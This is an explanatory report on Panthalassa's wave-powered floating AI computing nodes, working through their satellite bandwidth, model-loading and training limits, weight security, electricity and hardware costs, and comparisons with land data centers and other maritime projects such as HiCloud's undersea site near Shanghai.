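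The lasers are essential far from land. If an antenna needs a satellite at least 25 degrees above the horizon, a satellite 500 kilometers up can serve a circle with a radius of about 870 kilometers. Without lasers, the node and a ground station would both have to be inside that circle, so they could be at most about 1,740 kilometers (1,100 miles) apart. The lasers let Starlink offer service in international waters. Coverage is thinner in the far south because most of the satellites never travel beyond 53 degrees from the equator. A node at 45 degrees south would be under one of the busiest parts of the network, but one circling Antarctica at 60 degrees would be near the network's edge.

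Sheldon-Coulson told Latitude Media that the satellite link adds only about 100 milliseconds of delay. Starlink quotes less than 99 milliseconds for its mobile plans but warns of longer delays on oceans, and the retailer Best Buy tells customers to expect 25 to 50 milliseconds on land and possibly more than 100 at sea. Distance explains much of the delay. A signal sent 12,000 kilometers by laser between the Southern Ocean and California takes about 87 milliseconds for the round trip at the speed of light, plus time for switching and queues. Sheldon-Coulson's figure is therefore reasonable for a node near its customers but somewhat low for one on the other side of the world.

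Starlink's expected speeds for mobile plans are 80 to 250 megabits a second for downloads and 8 to 30 for uploads, with neither guaranteed. Faster downloads suit home internet users, who mostly download, but a node's product is the answers it uploads, which have to go out at the slower speed.

In February 2026, Starlink's *Service Plans* listed 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) a month at sea for $1,150. Spread over a month, that is about 3 megabits a second. Customers who use up the allowance can buy more data or continue at reduced speeds of 1 megabit a second for downloads and half a megabit for uploads. Buying in bulk saves little. *Starlink Global Priority Service* (2026), a price list from the reseller KVH, lists 25 terabytes for $25,150. Prices have probably risen since. *스타링크, 국내 상륙 1년도 안 돼 해상요금 53% 인상* (서, 2026) reports that SpaceX told resellers worldwide to expect an increase, and that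 South Korea's KT SAT planned to raise its price for an extra 50 gigabytes at sea by about 53 percent from November.

### How much text a node would send

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published unusually complete figures for one day of its service in February 2025. On average, about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips were at work, and in 24 hours they read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. That is about 1,070 tokens written per chip per second, averaged over all the chips, including those busy reading. An Ocean-4 node with 120 such chips would write about 129,000 tokens a second. A token is about four characters of English, or 32 bits, so the upload would be

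129,000 × 32 ≈ 4.1 million bits per second

or about 4 megabits. The incoming text would take about 15 megabits a second. Both fit within the low end of Starlink's range.

Newer chips would generate more data to upload. In September 2025 LMSYS, an open-source AI research group, measured about 13,400 tokens a second per chip on Nvidia's Blackwell system running DeepSeek's model, about seven times the rate of DeepSeek's own chips when they were only generating text. If everything else scaled equally, the node would upload about 30 megabits a second, the highest upload speed Starlink expects on a mobile plan. Ordinary text compression would cut that to about 10. An operator could also fit a second antenna. Starlink's standard model uses an average of 75 to 100 watts, according to Panbo, or about 0.05 percent of the node's output.

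The satellite link would cost little compared with what AI companies charge for tokens. At DeepSeek's rates, a node would generate about 340 billion tokens a month and move about 6 terabytes of data in both directions. That would cost around $6,400 at the February price, or about 2 cents per million tokens. AI companies usually charge at least tens of cents per million, even for inexpensive models.

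Lee's bandwidth limit is more serious for a fleet. A gigawatt fleet of 5,000 Ocean-4 nodes would upload 21 gigabits a second at DeepSeek's rates. SpaceX designed its V3 satellites to receive 160 gigabits a second from users, which it says is 24 times the capacity of the previous model. That implies about 7 gigabits a second for each older satellite. If 10,000 older satellites were spread evenly around the Earth, about ten would be over a circle 500 miles across at any moment, with some 70 gigabits a second of upload capacity among them. The fleet would use nearly a third of that capacity. With the newer chips and no compression, it would need about twice the total. Panthalassa could spread the nodes over more ocean, or SpaceX could launch more V3 satellites, but satellite capacity would still limit how many nodes Panthalassa could put in the best patch of waves.

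### Sending a model to sea

Loading a model requires the link to carry much more data than sending answers does. A model consists mainly of its parameters, or weights, the numbers it learned in training. One trillion parameters at 8 bits each make 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. At 200 megabits a second, the transfer takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. Across Starlink's range of speeds, it takes 9 to 28 hours. If the node had used up its monthly data and the owner bought no more, the transfer would take 93 days.

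A node with enough storage can keep answering requests with its old model during the 11 hours it takes to receive a new one. Sending one copy costs about $1,000 at the February price, so sending a separate copy to each of 5,000 nodes would cost about $5 million.

One node might download a model and pass it to its neighbors. Sheldon-Coulson says nodes within a certain distance of each other can communicate directly by radio, though he doesn't consider this a major part of the product. Two antennas 10 meters above the water have a clear line of sight for about 14 miles, except when passing wave crests block it. That is more than twice the distance between neighbors if 5,000 nodes were spread over a circle 500 miles across. The speed of these radios isn't public, so it is hard to tell how much time sharing would save.

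In port, a cable carrying 10 gigabits a second could load the same terabyte in 13 minutes, so it makes sense to load a model that way before departure. But AI companies replace their models much more often than every three to five years, the time between a node's visits to port. Sheldon-Coulson puts the trip home at a week or two, so recalling a node just to change its model would take far longer than downloading the new one by satellite.

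The model also has to fit in the memory of one node's chips, because the satellite link is too slow to split it across two nodes, but one node has enough memory. Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 Blackwell system has about 186 gigabytes, so 120 of them hold about 22 terabytes. A 1-terabyte model would fit on six chips with almost no memory to spare, and on eight with room for users' conversations. Even Ocean-3, with about 18 chips, could hold that model.

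### Why training across nodes is so hard

In the usual method of training on many machines, each machine holds a copy of the model and works on different text. After every step, the machines combine their corrections to the weights to keep the copies identical. For a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, one step's corrections come to 2 terabytes. A node uploading at 30 megabits a second would need about six days to send them. Training takes many thousands of steps, and a data center on land finishes each one in seconds.

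In *DiLoCo* (2023), Google DeepMind researchers reduced how often groups of chips exchange data by having each group train alone for about 500 steps before combining results. With eight groups, the model did as well as one trained with constant exchanges, while the groups communicated 500 times less. The company Prime Intellect used a similar method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers across three continents.

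Low-communication training could let a few nodes train a small model together, but it doesn't make them a substitute for a large training campus. For a rough calculation, suppose each of a node's 120 chips sustains a quadrillion operations a second and the node processes 4 million tokens per step. For a 10-billion-parameter model, 500 steps would take about 17 minutes, and sending the result at 8 bits per parameter would take 44 minutes. Longer gaps between exchanges or stronger compression could make that practical. For a trillion-parameter model that uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token, 500 steps would take a little over an hour, but sending the result would take three days. Sheldon-Coulson agrees that tightly connected clusters of 100 megawatts belong on land.

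Sheldon-Coulson is more hopeful about reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. The nodes would make the attempts and send them to a training cluster on land, which would update the weights. The attempts are mostly text, so they suit the link. But the updated weights have to go back to sea, and those of a trillion-parameter model would be 11 hours old when they arrived. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 (2025), with 32 billion parameters, showed that reinforcement learning can still work when the attempts come from slightly old weights. If the cluster changed only a small add-on to the model, 1 percent of its size, the update would take about 7 minutes to send. The plan could work well with updates that small, but poorly if every round changed the whole model.

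### Which work suits a node

The table sorts the main kinds of AI work by how well they fit one satellite link per node.

| Work | What crosses the link | Effect of the delay | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in batches, with no one waiting | A few megabits a second | Almost none | Very good |
| Typed chat | A few megabits a second | 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per answer | Good |
| Agents with long inputs | Mostly incoming text | Repeats with each call to land | Good with tools on board |
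| Reinforcement learning attempts | Text out, new weights in | Small | Good with small updates |
| Video generation | Megabytes per clip | Small | Fair |
| Image generation | About a megabyte per image | Small | Poor for fast models |
| Spoken conversation | Very little | Noticeable pauses | Poor |
| Training a large model across nodes | Terabytes per exchange | Minor next to the transfer time | Very poor |

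The satellite delay has a limited effect on chat because it occurs only once per answer. The node streams its words, so the rest follow the first at normal speed. The model also needs time to process the request before it writes anything, and for a long request this can take much longer than the satellite trip. Sheldon-Coulson rules out using the nodes for search results that must appear instantly or for controlling self-driving cars.

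An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Its input can be long, but a node can download 100,000 tokens of text, about 400 kilobytes, in a few hundredths of a second. Those tokens take up far more space in the chips' memory, about 7 gigabytes for DeepSeek's V3 and 52 for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The next request in the same task should therefore go to the same node, because another would have to process all the text again. If the agent's tools are on land, a thousand calls in a row at 0.15 seconds each would add two and a half minutes. An operator could avoid most of this delay by running the tools on board, although web pages would still have to come from land.

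The slow upload is an obstacle for image generation. Divided among 120 chips, 30 megabits a second lets each chip send one 1-megabyte image every 32 seconds, while fast image models need only a few seconds to make one. Generating video may be easier. An 8-second clip of about 5 megabytes would take 160 seconds to send over a chip's share of the link, but generating it can also take minutes of chip time. Analyzing video is easier still because the link downloads faster than it uploads. An hour of high-definition video would take about 90 seconds to download.

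Some customers can't use a node, however good the link is. Rules on health, financial or government records may require the data to stay in a particular country, and a node on the high seas is outside every country's territory.

### Dropped links and one supplier

Starlink aims for availability of at least 99 percent, which allows up to about 88 hours of interruption a year. In Panthalassa's simulations, its less reliable designs have full power about 99 percent of the time. If the two kinds of interruption were independent, a node with one of these designs would have both full power and a connection about 98 percent of the time.

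A short break in the link barely affects batch work. The node can keep computing and store its answers, which at DeepSeek's rates amount to about 2 gigabytes an hour. When the link returns, the node would send an hour's backlog in less than 10 minutes at 30 megabits a second. It would run out of work only if it hadn't downloaded enough requests in advance. Chat users can't wait for the link to return, so the service on land would have to send their requests elsewhere.

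Storms could interrupt the link when the node has the most power. Starlink says weather, antenna angle and damage can affect service. Panbo compares three antennas. The two approved for use in motion are rated for winds of 60 miles an hour or a little more, which Southern Ocean storms exceed. The third can withstand 165 miles an hour, but Starlink intends it only for fixed sites. Panthalassa will need a tougher marine antenna, and a spare because nobody will be there to replace one.

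A spare antenna doesn't help if the whole network fails. In July 2025 a software fault cut off Starlink users around the world for about two and a half hours. Shipping companies guard against this by paying for other networks. MarineLink's *Speedcast Delivers Connectivity Services to Wallenius Wilhelmsen RoRo Vessels* (2026) describes 41 ships that use both Starlink and its competitor OneWeb, with mobile phone networks and Iridium's satellites as backup. More than 80 ships owned by Oldendorff combine Starlink with older satellites in much higher orbits, according to MarineLink's *Marlink Expands Partnership with Oldendorff through Starlink Deployment* (2026). An Iridium link carries less than a megabit a second, which is enough to steer a node and check its condition but not to deliver its work.

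Depending on SpaceX is also a commercial risk. By May 2026, The Next Web's *SpaceX raises Starlink prices across every consumer plan* had counted at least five changes that year to Starlink's prices, plans or features, including some price cuts for businesses. In July, Aviation Week's *SpaceX Doubles Starlink Service Prices For Bizav* reported that SpaceX had doubled its prices for business jets. Panthalassa could afford the same increase, because at DeepSeek's rates its data would still cost only about 4 cents per million tokens. It would be much worse if SpaceX refused to serve the nodes or to give them enough capacity. SpaceX has a possible motive, since its chief executive, Elon Musk, has advocated data centers in space, as The Jerusalem Post notes. Those data centers would compete with Panthalassa for some customers.

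### Guarding the data and the weights

If Panthalassa encrypts the traffic between its computers on land and each node, SpaceX won't be able to read the data it carries. Steering commands need the same protection, because an intruder who could send them might order a whole fleet off course.

The harder problem is that the chips have to decrypt requests and weights to use them. A data center on land has guards, locked cages and police nearby, but a node has no crew, and a ship could tow it away. The weights of a leading model cost a great deal to develop and fit on a few storage drives, so stealing them might justify the voyage.

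Panthalassa could keep the stored weights encrypted and hold the keys on land. A node would receive a key only after proving that its hardware and software were unaltered, and it would erase the key if someone opened the compartment. Recent Nvidia chips support part of this through confidential computing, which encrypts data while the machine is using it. But in October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on such systems that uses equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which is easier to prevent in a guarded building than on an uncrewed vessel.

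Rough seas offer some protection, because the waves that keep mechanics off a node would also hinder thieves, though they would not stop a navy. Panthalassa has not published its security design, and an AI company with valuable secret weights has good reason to wait for one. Open-weight models are a more natural first workload, because anyone can download them and a thief would gain nothing by stealing the weights. Customers' requests would still need protection.

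## What computing at sea would cost

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, so operators compete for that work largely on price. Sheldon-Coulson says wave power will give Panthalassa an advantage. At the factory opening in November, he told OPB that it would be "the cheapest green electrons on the planet". That promise depends on forecasts of what a node and its electricity will cost. Panthalassa has not published the calculations behind either forecast.

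### Where the company's figures come from

Latitude Media reported in May 2026 that Panthalassa estimated a full-scale node costs $1 million to $1.5 million to manufacture, not counting logistics and maintenance. The figure is a forecast for the larger nodes planned for southern waters, which the company has not yet built.

The figure given for the cost of electricity has changed over time. TBPN Digest's summary of a June 2025 interview gives 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Capacity's *Paypal founder, Peter Thiel backs $140m floating data centres powered by waves* (2026) gives a cost as low as 2 cents if the company scales up. Live in the Future's *Panthalassa Claims It Can Run AI on Ocean Waves for $0.02/kWh* (2026) attributes the 2-cent figure to remarks Sheldon-Coulson made to the trade publication DatacenterDynamics.

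Later in May, Sheldon-Coulson said on Latitude Media's podcast that the company has designs that reach 2 cents, but that the best design usually comes out at 3.5 to 4 cents. Expensive chips justify spending more on the hull and battery to keep them running. The widely repeated 2-cent figure is therefore for a cheaper node than the one he would choose for AI.

He also broke down the cost of a node. Leaving out the battery, steel is about half of the cost. The turbine, generator and power electronics are about a quarter, and marine coatings are slightly less than a quarter. The battery usually costs about as much as the steel, so in a node with one, each is about a third of the total.

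### Working out the cost of a kilowatt-hour

Engineers compare power sources by levelized cost, which Utility Dive defines as the estimated cost of energy over a plant's life, based on factors such as construction, fuel and financing. A node burns no fuel, so the formula is short:

levelized cost = (annual capital charge + annual upkeep) ÷ kilowatt-hours per year

The capital charge works like a mortgage payment. It repays the construction cost, with interest, in equal yearly amounts:

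annual capital charge = C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where C is the construction cost, r the interest rate and n the number of years. For a $1.5 million node over 15 years at 10 percent, the charge is about $197,000 a year. A node that averaged 1 megawatt would generate 8.76 million kilowatt-hours a year, at 2.3 cents each. A node that averaged 200 kilowatts would generate a fifth as much, at 11.3 cents each.

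The table shows the same calculation for both ends of the company's cost range. The results are illustrative because Panthalassa has not said what a 200-kilowatt node costs. They also exclude upkeep.

| Average output | $1 million node | $1.5 million node |
|---|---|---|
| 200 kW | 7.5 cents | 11.3 cents |
| 400 kW | 3.8 cents | 5.6 cents |
| 1 MW | 1.5 cents | 2.3 cents |

Sheldon-Coulson's figure of 3.5 to 4 cents matches a $1 million node that averages 400 kilowatts, which he expects to be the most economical size. To reach 2 cents on the same terms, a $1 million node would have to average 750 kilowatts, and a $1.5 million node would have to average more than a megawatt.

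A hull that cheap is probably too small for so much power. A float 15 meters across with a tube 4 meters wide and 60 meters long, all made of steel 20 millimeters thick, would weigh about 230 tonnes. If rolled and welded steel costs $2,500 a tonne, the hull would cost about $570,000, which fits the company's range if steel is half the total. The hull of a node 30 meters across would weigh about 560 tonnes and cost $1.4 million without a turbine or paint, which is nearly all of the company's upper figure.

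The 15-meter float would deliver about 265 kilowatts to the chips if it absorbed a quarter of the wave power that crosses it in the average southern sea, a good result for a heaving buoy, and lost a third of that on the way. If it cost $1.15 million in total, twice the cost of its steel, the electricity would cost about 6.5 cents per kilowatt-hour before upkeep. The assumed plate thickness and steel price could easily be off by half, but the estimate suggests that the company's preferred 3.5 to 4 cents is ambitious and 2 cents is very unlikely.

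If upkeep came to 5 percent of a $1.5 million node's cost each year, or $75,000, it would add 2.1 cents per kilowatt-hour at 400 kilowatts and 4.3 cents at 200. Recovering a failed node could cost much more. A ship that fetched one from 1,000 miles out would be away for about ten days and, at $20,000 a day, would cost $200,000, as much as the node's capital charge for a year. Sheldon-Coulson accepts that recovering every node this way "would start to break your cost structure", but he expects only about one in a thousand to fail badly enough to need it.

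The interest rate matters too, because developers spend nearly all the money before generating any electricity. The investment bank Lazard assumes in *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026) that developers borrow 60 percent of a project's cost at 8 percent and raise the rest from shareholders who expect 12 percent. The weighted average is 9.6 percent before tax, close to the 10 percent used here, but Lazard applies it to proven technologies. Investors in a new kind of vessel would probably want a higher return. At 15 percent, electricity from the $1 million, 400-kilowatt node would cost 4.9 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 3.8.

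### How that compares with other electricity

The next table gives published costs in cents per kilowatt-hour. The world figures come from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), as reported in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) and pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). The American ranges are Lazard's and exclude subsidies.

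| Source | World, 2025 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 3.3 on average | 3.7–9.9 |
| Solar | 4.4 on average | 4.0–9.8 |
| Solar with storage | 5.4–8.2, around the clock in sunny regions | 6.1–15.6 |
| Offshore wind | 7.8 on average | 10.5–16.7 |
| New combined-cycle gas | more than 10 for new gas plants | 5.1–12.9 |

BloombergNEF's 2025 benchmarks, which PV Tech (2026) reports, are similar, at 3.9 cents for solar and 10.2 for combined-cycle gas.

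Existing wave power costs far more than any of these. Live in the Future gives a range of 20 to 73.5 cents, which it credits to IRENA and a US national laboratory. The article contains errors elsewhere, including the launch date of Ocean-2, so the range is only a rough guide. The article also cites an IRENA projection of about 7 cents by the mid-2030s. Panthalassa forecasts that it will reach roughly half that cost sooner.

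The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) warns in *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) that comparing levelized costs directly across technologies is misleading. A kilowatt-hour of solar power at noon is less useful to a data center than one that arrives at night. The fairest comparison for a node that runs almost constantly is therefore solar with enough storage to run around the clock. If Panthalassa achieved 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, its power would be cheaper than that from even the cheapest of these solar-plus-storage sites today. At 6.5 cents plus upkeep, it would be near or above the top of their range.

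But pv magazine reports that IRENA expects the cost of around-the-clock solar to fall by another 30 percent by 2030 and by around 40 percent by 2035. That would bring the 2035 range to 3.2 to 4.9 cents, about the same as Panthalassa's preferred design. In the United States, however, Lazard found that the costs of solar, wind and storage all rose in 2026, partly because of tariffs.

### A node against a building

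Latitude Media compares Panthalassa's range of $1 million to $1.5 million per node with an average data center cost of $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025, a figure from the real estate company JLL. The comparison depends on how much power each node averages. At $1.5 million per node, a megawatt would cost $1.5 million if each node averaged one megawatt, $3.75 million if each averaged 400 kilowatts, and $7.5 million if each averaged 200 kilowatts. The average data center could therefore cost about seven times as much per megawatt as the nodes, or less than 1.5 times as much.

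The two figures also cover different things. JLL's most likely includes the building and its electrical and cooling equipment but not the chips, since $10.7 million would not buy a megawatt of leading AI chips. It probably doesn't include a power plant either, so the land operator still has to buy electricity. The node's price includes its power plant but not logistics or maintenance, and Panthalassa hasn't said whether it covers the sealed compartment, custom racks and heat exchangers that replace the building's equipment.

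Sheldon-Coulson rightly argues that people should compare a node with a power plant and a data center together, because it replaces both. Spread over 15 years at 10 percent, a data center building at $10.7 million per megawatt costs 16 cents for every kilowatt-hour the chips use, which is more than the electricity costs almost anywhere in the table. Avoiding the building could therefore save Panthalassa more than cheap power does.

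### What idle chips cost

The chips cost much more than either the node or the building. Sheldon-Coulson says the node can easily be only a fifth to a tenth of the total cost, especially once the chips have been replaced several times. A 2024 estimate by HSBC analysts supports this. They estimated that Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips would sell for about $3 million, or $42,000 per chip including its share of the rack. At that price, a 200-kilowatt node with 120 chips would carry about $5 million of hardware. If the node itself cost $1.5 million, it would be 23 percent of the initial cost and 9 percent of the total after three sets of chips.

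The following example compares that node with the same 120 chips on land. The chips last four years, and the node and building last 15, all financed at 10 percent. Upkeep is 5 percent of construction cost in both places. Electricity on land costs 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, the middle of Lazard's range for combined-cycle gas, and cooling and other overhead add 20 percent to the power used. The node's satellite data costs the February price.

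| Yearly cost | At sea | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $1,577,000 | $1,577,000 |
| Node or building | $197,000 | $281,000 |
| Upkeep | $75,000 | $107,000 |
| Electricity | included in the node | $189,000 |
| Satellite data | $77,000 | none |
| Total | $1,926,000 | $2,155,000 |

If both sites ran all the time, computing at sea would be about 11 percent cheaper than on land. The node would lose that advantage if its uptime, the share of possible chip-hours that its chips spend working, fell to about 89 percent. Its computing costs $1.85 per chip-hour at 99 percent uptime and $2.04 at 90 percent, because the same yearly bill covers fewer hours. Computing at the land site costs $2.05 per chip-hour at 99.9 percent uptime.

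Each percentage point of lost uptime costs the node about $19,000 a year, slightly more than a 1-cent increase in the cost of each kilowatt-hour. This is why Sheldon-Coulson would accept power at 4 cents instead of 2 for a more reliable node. Raising uptime from 99 to 99.8 percent, the range in the company's simulations, would be worth about $15,000 a year, enough to finance $117,000 of equipment. At IRENA's 2025 average of $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage, that would buy a battery that could supply 200 kilowatts for about four hours. A larger battery would have to prevent longer outages to pay for itself, which explains why the node's battery is modest.

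Breakdowns could lower uptime to 89 percent, though weak waves are unlikely to if the simulations are roughly right. A node whose turbine fails 1,000 miles out loses at least 1,600 hours of operation. One such failure every four years would lower uptime by almost 5 percentage points. Failed chips also stay idle until the node returns, while a technician on land can replace them. If 38 of the 120 chips failed at a steady rate over four years, which is probably too pessimistic, the average loss of computing capacity would be 16 percentage points. If only five failed, it would be 2 points.

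Sheldon-Coulson told Latitude Media that the company's models use failure rates from real deployments, including those of the most failure-prone GPUs. The modeled availability is about 1 percentage point lower than on land if nodes go out and return at the right intervals. Panthalassa could also choose sturdier chips. He mentions accelerators with less high-bandwidth memory, which often fails, and ordinary processors for the tools that AI agents use. Cheaper chips would also reduce the cost of each idle hour.

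Losing whole nodes would also be expensive. A node that sank with new chips would be a $6.5 million loss, so losing 1 percent of nodes a year would add as much as $65,000 to each node's yearly cost, more than a quarter of the saving. Live in the Future notes that there is not yet an insurance market for floating AI data centers.

If the $1.5 million node were more powerful, averaging 400 kilowatts and carrying 240 chips, computing at sea would be 17 percent cheaper than on land at equal uptime, and the node's uptime could fall to 83 percent before it lost that advantage. Chips account for 73 percent of the land site's yearly cost, so even if the node and satellite data were free, computing at sea could save no more than 27 percent.

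The example assumes the land site can get power. A customer facing a wait of years for a grid connection might pay more for a node available sooner, and then Panthalassa wouldn't have to be cheaper. But it currently has no commercial nodes to offer.

### What cutting the cable saves

Cost estimates for undersea cables vary widely. Construction Digital says a cable can cost more than $1 million per kilometer and requires specialist vessels to lay it. Robertson's estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars for a handful of miles implies at least $10 million per kilometer, and probably more. That seems high for a small wave farm. According to OPB, Oregon State University's entire wave energy hub, about 7 miles offshore near Newport, cost $80 million. Robertson may have had much larger power links in mind.

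Even at the low estimate, a cable is expensive for a small project. For a 20-megawatt wave farm 10 kilometers from shore that averages 30 percent of its maximum output, a $10 million cable financed on the same terms as the node would add 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is more than the 2 cents Panthalassa hopes to pay for all of its power. A connection that cost as much as the whole Newport hub would add 20 cents.

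At the low estimate, a 500-mile cable alone would cost $800 million. A gigawatt fleet could conceivably spread that cost over enough electricity, but it would also need moorings, smaller cables between the nodes and equipment to convert the power.

Without a cable, though, a node can't sell electricity to the grid if demand for its computing falls, so Panthalassa would have to find another use for the power on board. TBPN Digest lists bitcoin mining as a fallback at 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the company is also considering synthetic fuels. Both would probably bring in much less per kilowatt-hour than AI, so a node that generated power at 8 or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour might be worth running only with AI chips.

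### Why earlier wave companies failed

Wave power has never become a profitable industry on a large scale. Latitude Media cites an estimate that the global market was worth about $1 billion in 2025, but notes that official numbers are hard to find. Many companies founded since the 1990s have closed or left energy production, which Latitude Media attributes mostly to a lack of funding and the difficulty of keeping expensive equipment in the ocean.

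Both problems affected Pelamis, the Scottish company that built the hinged converter. In 2008 it installed three machines off Portugal, but technical trouble and the financial collapse of the project's main owner stopped them after about two months. Pelamis then tested an improved model off Orkney. In 2014 its directors called in administrators because they could not raise the money for further development. Live in the Future says the company had spent more than $100 million, and blames failures like this one on seas that destroyed hardware faster than revenue could pay for maintenance. Costly repairs and low income would have made investors harder to find.

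The Australian company Oceanlinx depended even more heavily on one machine. In March 2014 its 3,000-tonne converter was damaged beyond repair while being towed to its site, and the company collapsed within weeks. Latitude Media does not give separate causes for the failures of AW-Energy and AquaHarmonics in 2025. AquaHarmonics, which was working on an offshore buoy, had won the US Department of Energy's $1.5 million Wave Energy Prize in 2016, an amount that would buy about one Panthalassa node.

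These companies mostly planned to sell electricity to the grid, where they had to compete with wind and solar at a few cents per kilowatt-hour. In the example above, the land site spends about 33 cents on its building, upkeep and electricity for every kilowatt-hour its chips use. Panthalassa could spend nearly that much, including satellite data, and still match the land site's costs if its uptime were equally good. An AI company is therefore a much better customer for expensive wave power than a utility. But it also needs the wave machine to run more reliably, because a grid can draw on other plants when the machine stops, while the chips on a node have no other power source once the battery is empty.

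Robertson's argument about funding is strongest in a case like Oceanlinx's, where one accident ended the company. Panthalassa could lose an Ocean-3 node and build another, but its money still limits how often it can start again with a new design. Its main prototypes date from 2021, 2024 and 2026, a new generation every two to three years. If it spent $100 million a year, the $140 million announced in May and the $250 million announced in December would last about four years, long enough for one or two more generations.

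## Other designs for data centers at sea

Panthalassa is one of more than a dozen groups working on data centers on or under the sea, and most of the others plan to stay much closer to land. Seawater can cool nearly all of these designs, so they differ mainly in where they get their power, according to *The Merits of Maritime Data Centers* (2026), a newsletter from the investment firm Konvoy. Some would generate electricity at sea, as Panthalassa does, while others would take it from a cable or from a power plant on another ship.

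| Project | Power | Link to land | Location | Planned size | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panthalassa | Waves | Satellite | Open ocean | 200 kW per Ocean-4 node | First Ocean-3 about to sail |
| HiCloud | Offshore wind and grid | Seabed cable | 10 km off Shanghai | 24 MW | 2.3 MW pilot running |
| Drogue | Ocean heat | Probably satellite | Warm, deep water | 2.5 MW or more | Prototype due early 2028 |
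| Aikido | Wind and batteries | Probably cable | Floating wind sites | 10–12 MW per platform | First commercial unit due 2028 |
| Mocean | Waves, sun and batteries | Satellite | North Sea at first | 500 kW per node | Pilot due 2028 |
| DeepGreen | Tides | Probably cable | Seabed near shore | Not public | Applying for study permits |
| Mitsui O.S.K. Lines | Shore or power ship | Port cable | In port | Not public | Operation possible from 2027 |
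| Keppel | Shore or gas | Port cable | Near shore, Singapore | Group of modules | Proposed in 2020 |
| Yokohama trial | Sun and batteries | At the pier | In port | Small test unit | Running since March |

### The undersea data center near Shanghai

HiCloud, a Chinese company, developed an undersea data center off Shanghai's Lingang district. China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) confirms that it officially opened in May. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported the same month that the pilot phase was running at 2.3 megawatts, roughly equal to 12 Ocean-4 nodes. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, the plant has 192 racks of about 12 kilowatts each, also about 2.3 megawatts in total. Data Center Frontier and Konvoy both describe it as a 24-megawatt facility that reached full commercial operation in 2026, but China Daily gives 24 megawatts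 as the planned capacity, about ten times that of the working plant. In June, Caixin Global (2026) reported that the second phase would break ground later in the year.

The budget of 1.6 billion yuan for the Shanghai underwater data center covers both phases, according to Xinhua's *World's first wind-powered commercial underwater data center project launched in Shanghai* (2025). That was about $226 million when Shanghai Municipal Government's *China completes construction of world's first wind-powered underwater data center* (2025) was published. For 24 megawatts, it comes to $9.4 million per megawatt, slightly less than JLL's average of $10.7 million for a data center on land. The actual cost may differ, because most of the plant hadn't been built when officials gave the figure.

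A steel platform above the water holds the power equipment. Below it, a cylindrical cabin with four floors of server racks stands on piles in 10 meters of water. Some accounts put the servers 35 meters down, probably through confusion with HiCloud's earlier site off Hainan, where Xinhua gives a depth of more than 30 meters. Refrigerant carries heat from the servers to the sea without a powered pump. It probably boils near the servers, rises as vapor and condenses where seawater cools the pipes. *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (Zhang, 2026) reports that two 35-kilovolt cables connect the plant. Optical fibers in the cables carry its data, so it avoids the satellite delay and limited upload bandwidth of a Panthalassa node.

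The reported electricity saving of 22.8 percent is a forecast. The municipal government wrote that engineers had designed the plant to achieve it, and Lin-gang Special Area's *World's first underwater data center drives sustainable computing* (2026) attributes it to estimates. CGTN reported that the completed plant could save 61 million kilowatt-hours a year. The two figures agree if the plant draws a full 24 megawatts all year, because it would then use 210 million kilowatt-hours, while a land-based center doing the same work would use about 272 million. On the same assumptions, the pilot would save only about 6 million kilowatt-hours a year.

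Other published figures imply a saving of 18 to 40 percent. Huanqiu gives a PUE of 1.4 to 1.6 for centers on land and 1.15 or less for the undersea plant, a saving of 18 to 28 percent. Su Yang, HiCloud's general manager, told Xinhua that the saving would be 30 to 40 percent, but he assumed that cooling takes 40 to 50 percent of a land center's power. Compared with Google's average PUE of 1.09, the Shanghai plant would use about 5 percent more electricity. Its efficiency may vary with the seasons, because the sea there averages 15 °C but gets much warmer in summer. By December 2026 the plant had not run for a full year.

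The nearby wind farm supplies the data center less directly than official descriptions suggest. The farm has a maximum output of 200 megawatts and generates more than 500 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 57 megawatts. The pilot needs little more than 1 percent of the maximum, which the turbines can supply in all but the calmest hours. The full plant would need 12 percent of the maximum, and the farm will often produce less than that. To keep the renewable share above the promised 95 percent, HiCloud would probably have to buy green power from elsewhere through the grid. Caixin Global reports that the plant already has a grid connection and backup diesel generators.

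Despite its cable to the wind farm, HiCloud also buys its green electricity through the state grid. It pays about 0.75 yuan (11 cents) per kilowatt-hour, more than double the price of buying directly from the farm. If the pilot runs at 2.3 megawatts around the clock, its power costs about $2.2 million a year. If China changed its electricity rules to allow direct purchase, HiCloud could save more than half of that, compared with the roughly $650,000 it saves on electricity through seawater cooling.

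Maintenance may be easier than at earlier undersea sites. Caixin Global says that moving the power equipment to the platform greatly reduced maintenance costs, and a Huanqiu reporter described seeing the servers inside, so people can apparently enter the cabin. Su told Xinhua that the Hainan site had had no server failures and needed no on-site maintenance since operations began in December 2022, but this is a company claim without published data. *Underwater data center linked to offshore wind farm off Shanghai coast*, a Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce summary of a South China Morning Post report, still lists maintenance, missing technical standards and economic viability among the technology's problems.

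### Drogue and the heat of the ocean

Drogue, a startup in Washington, D.C., wants to power floating data centers using the temperature difference between the ocean's surface and its depths. In November 2026 it disclosed raising $20 million from investors including Toyota Ventures, according to Climate Solutions News' *Drogue Raises $20m to Power Floating Data Centres With Ocean Heat* (2026). It is buying its first ship and plans to send a prototype to sea in early 2028.

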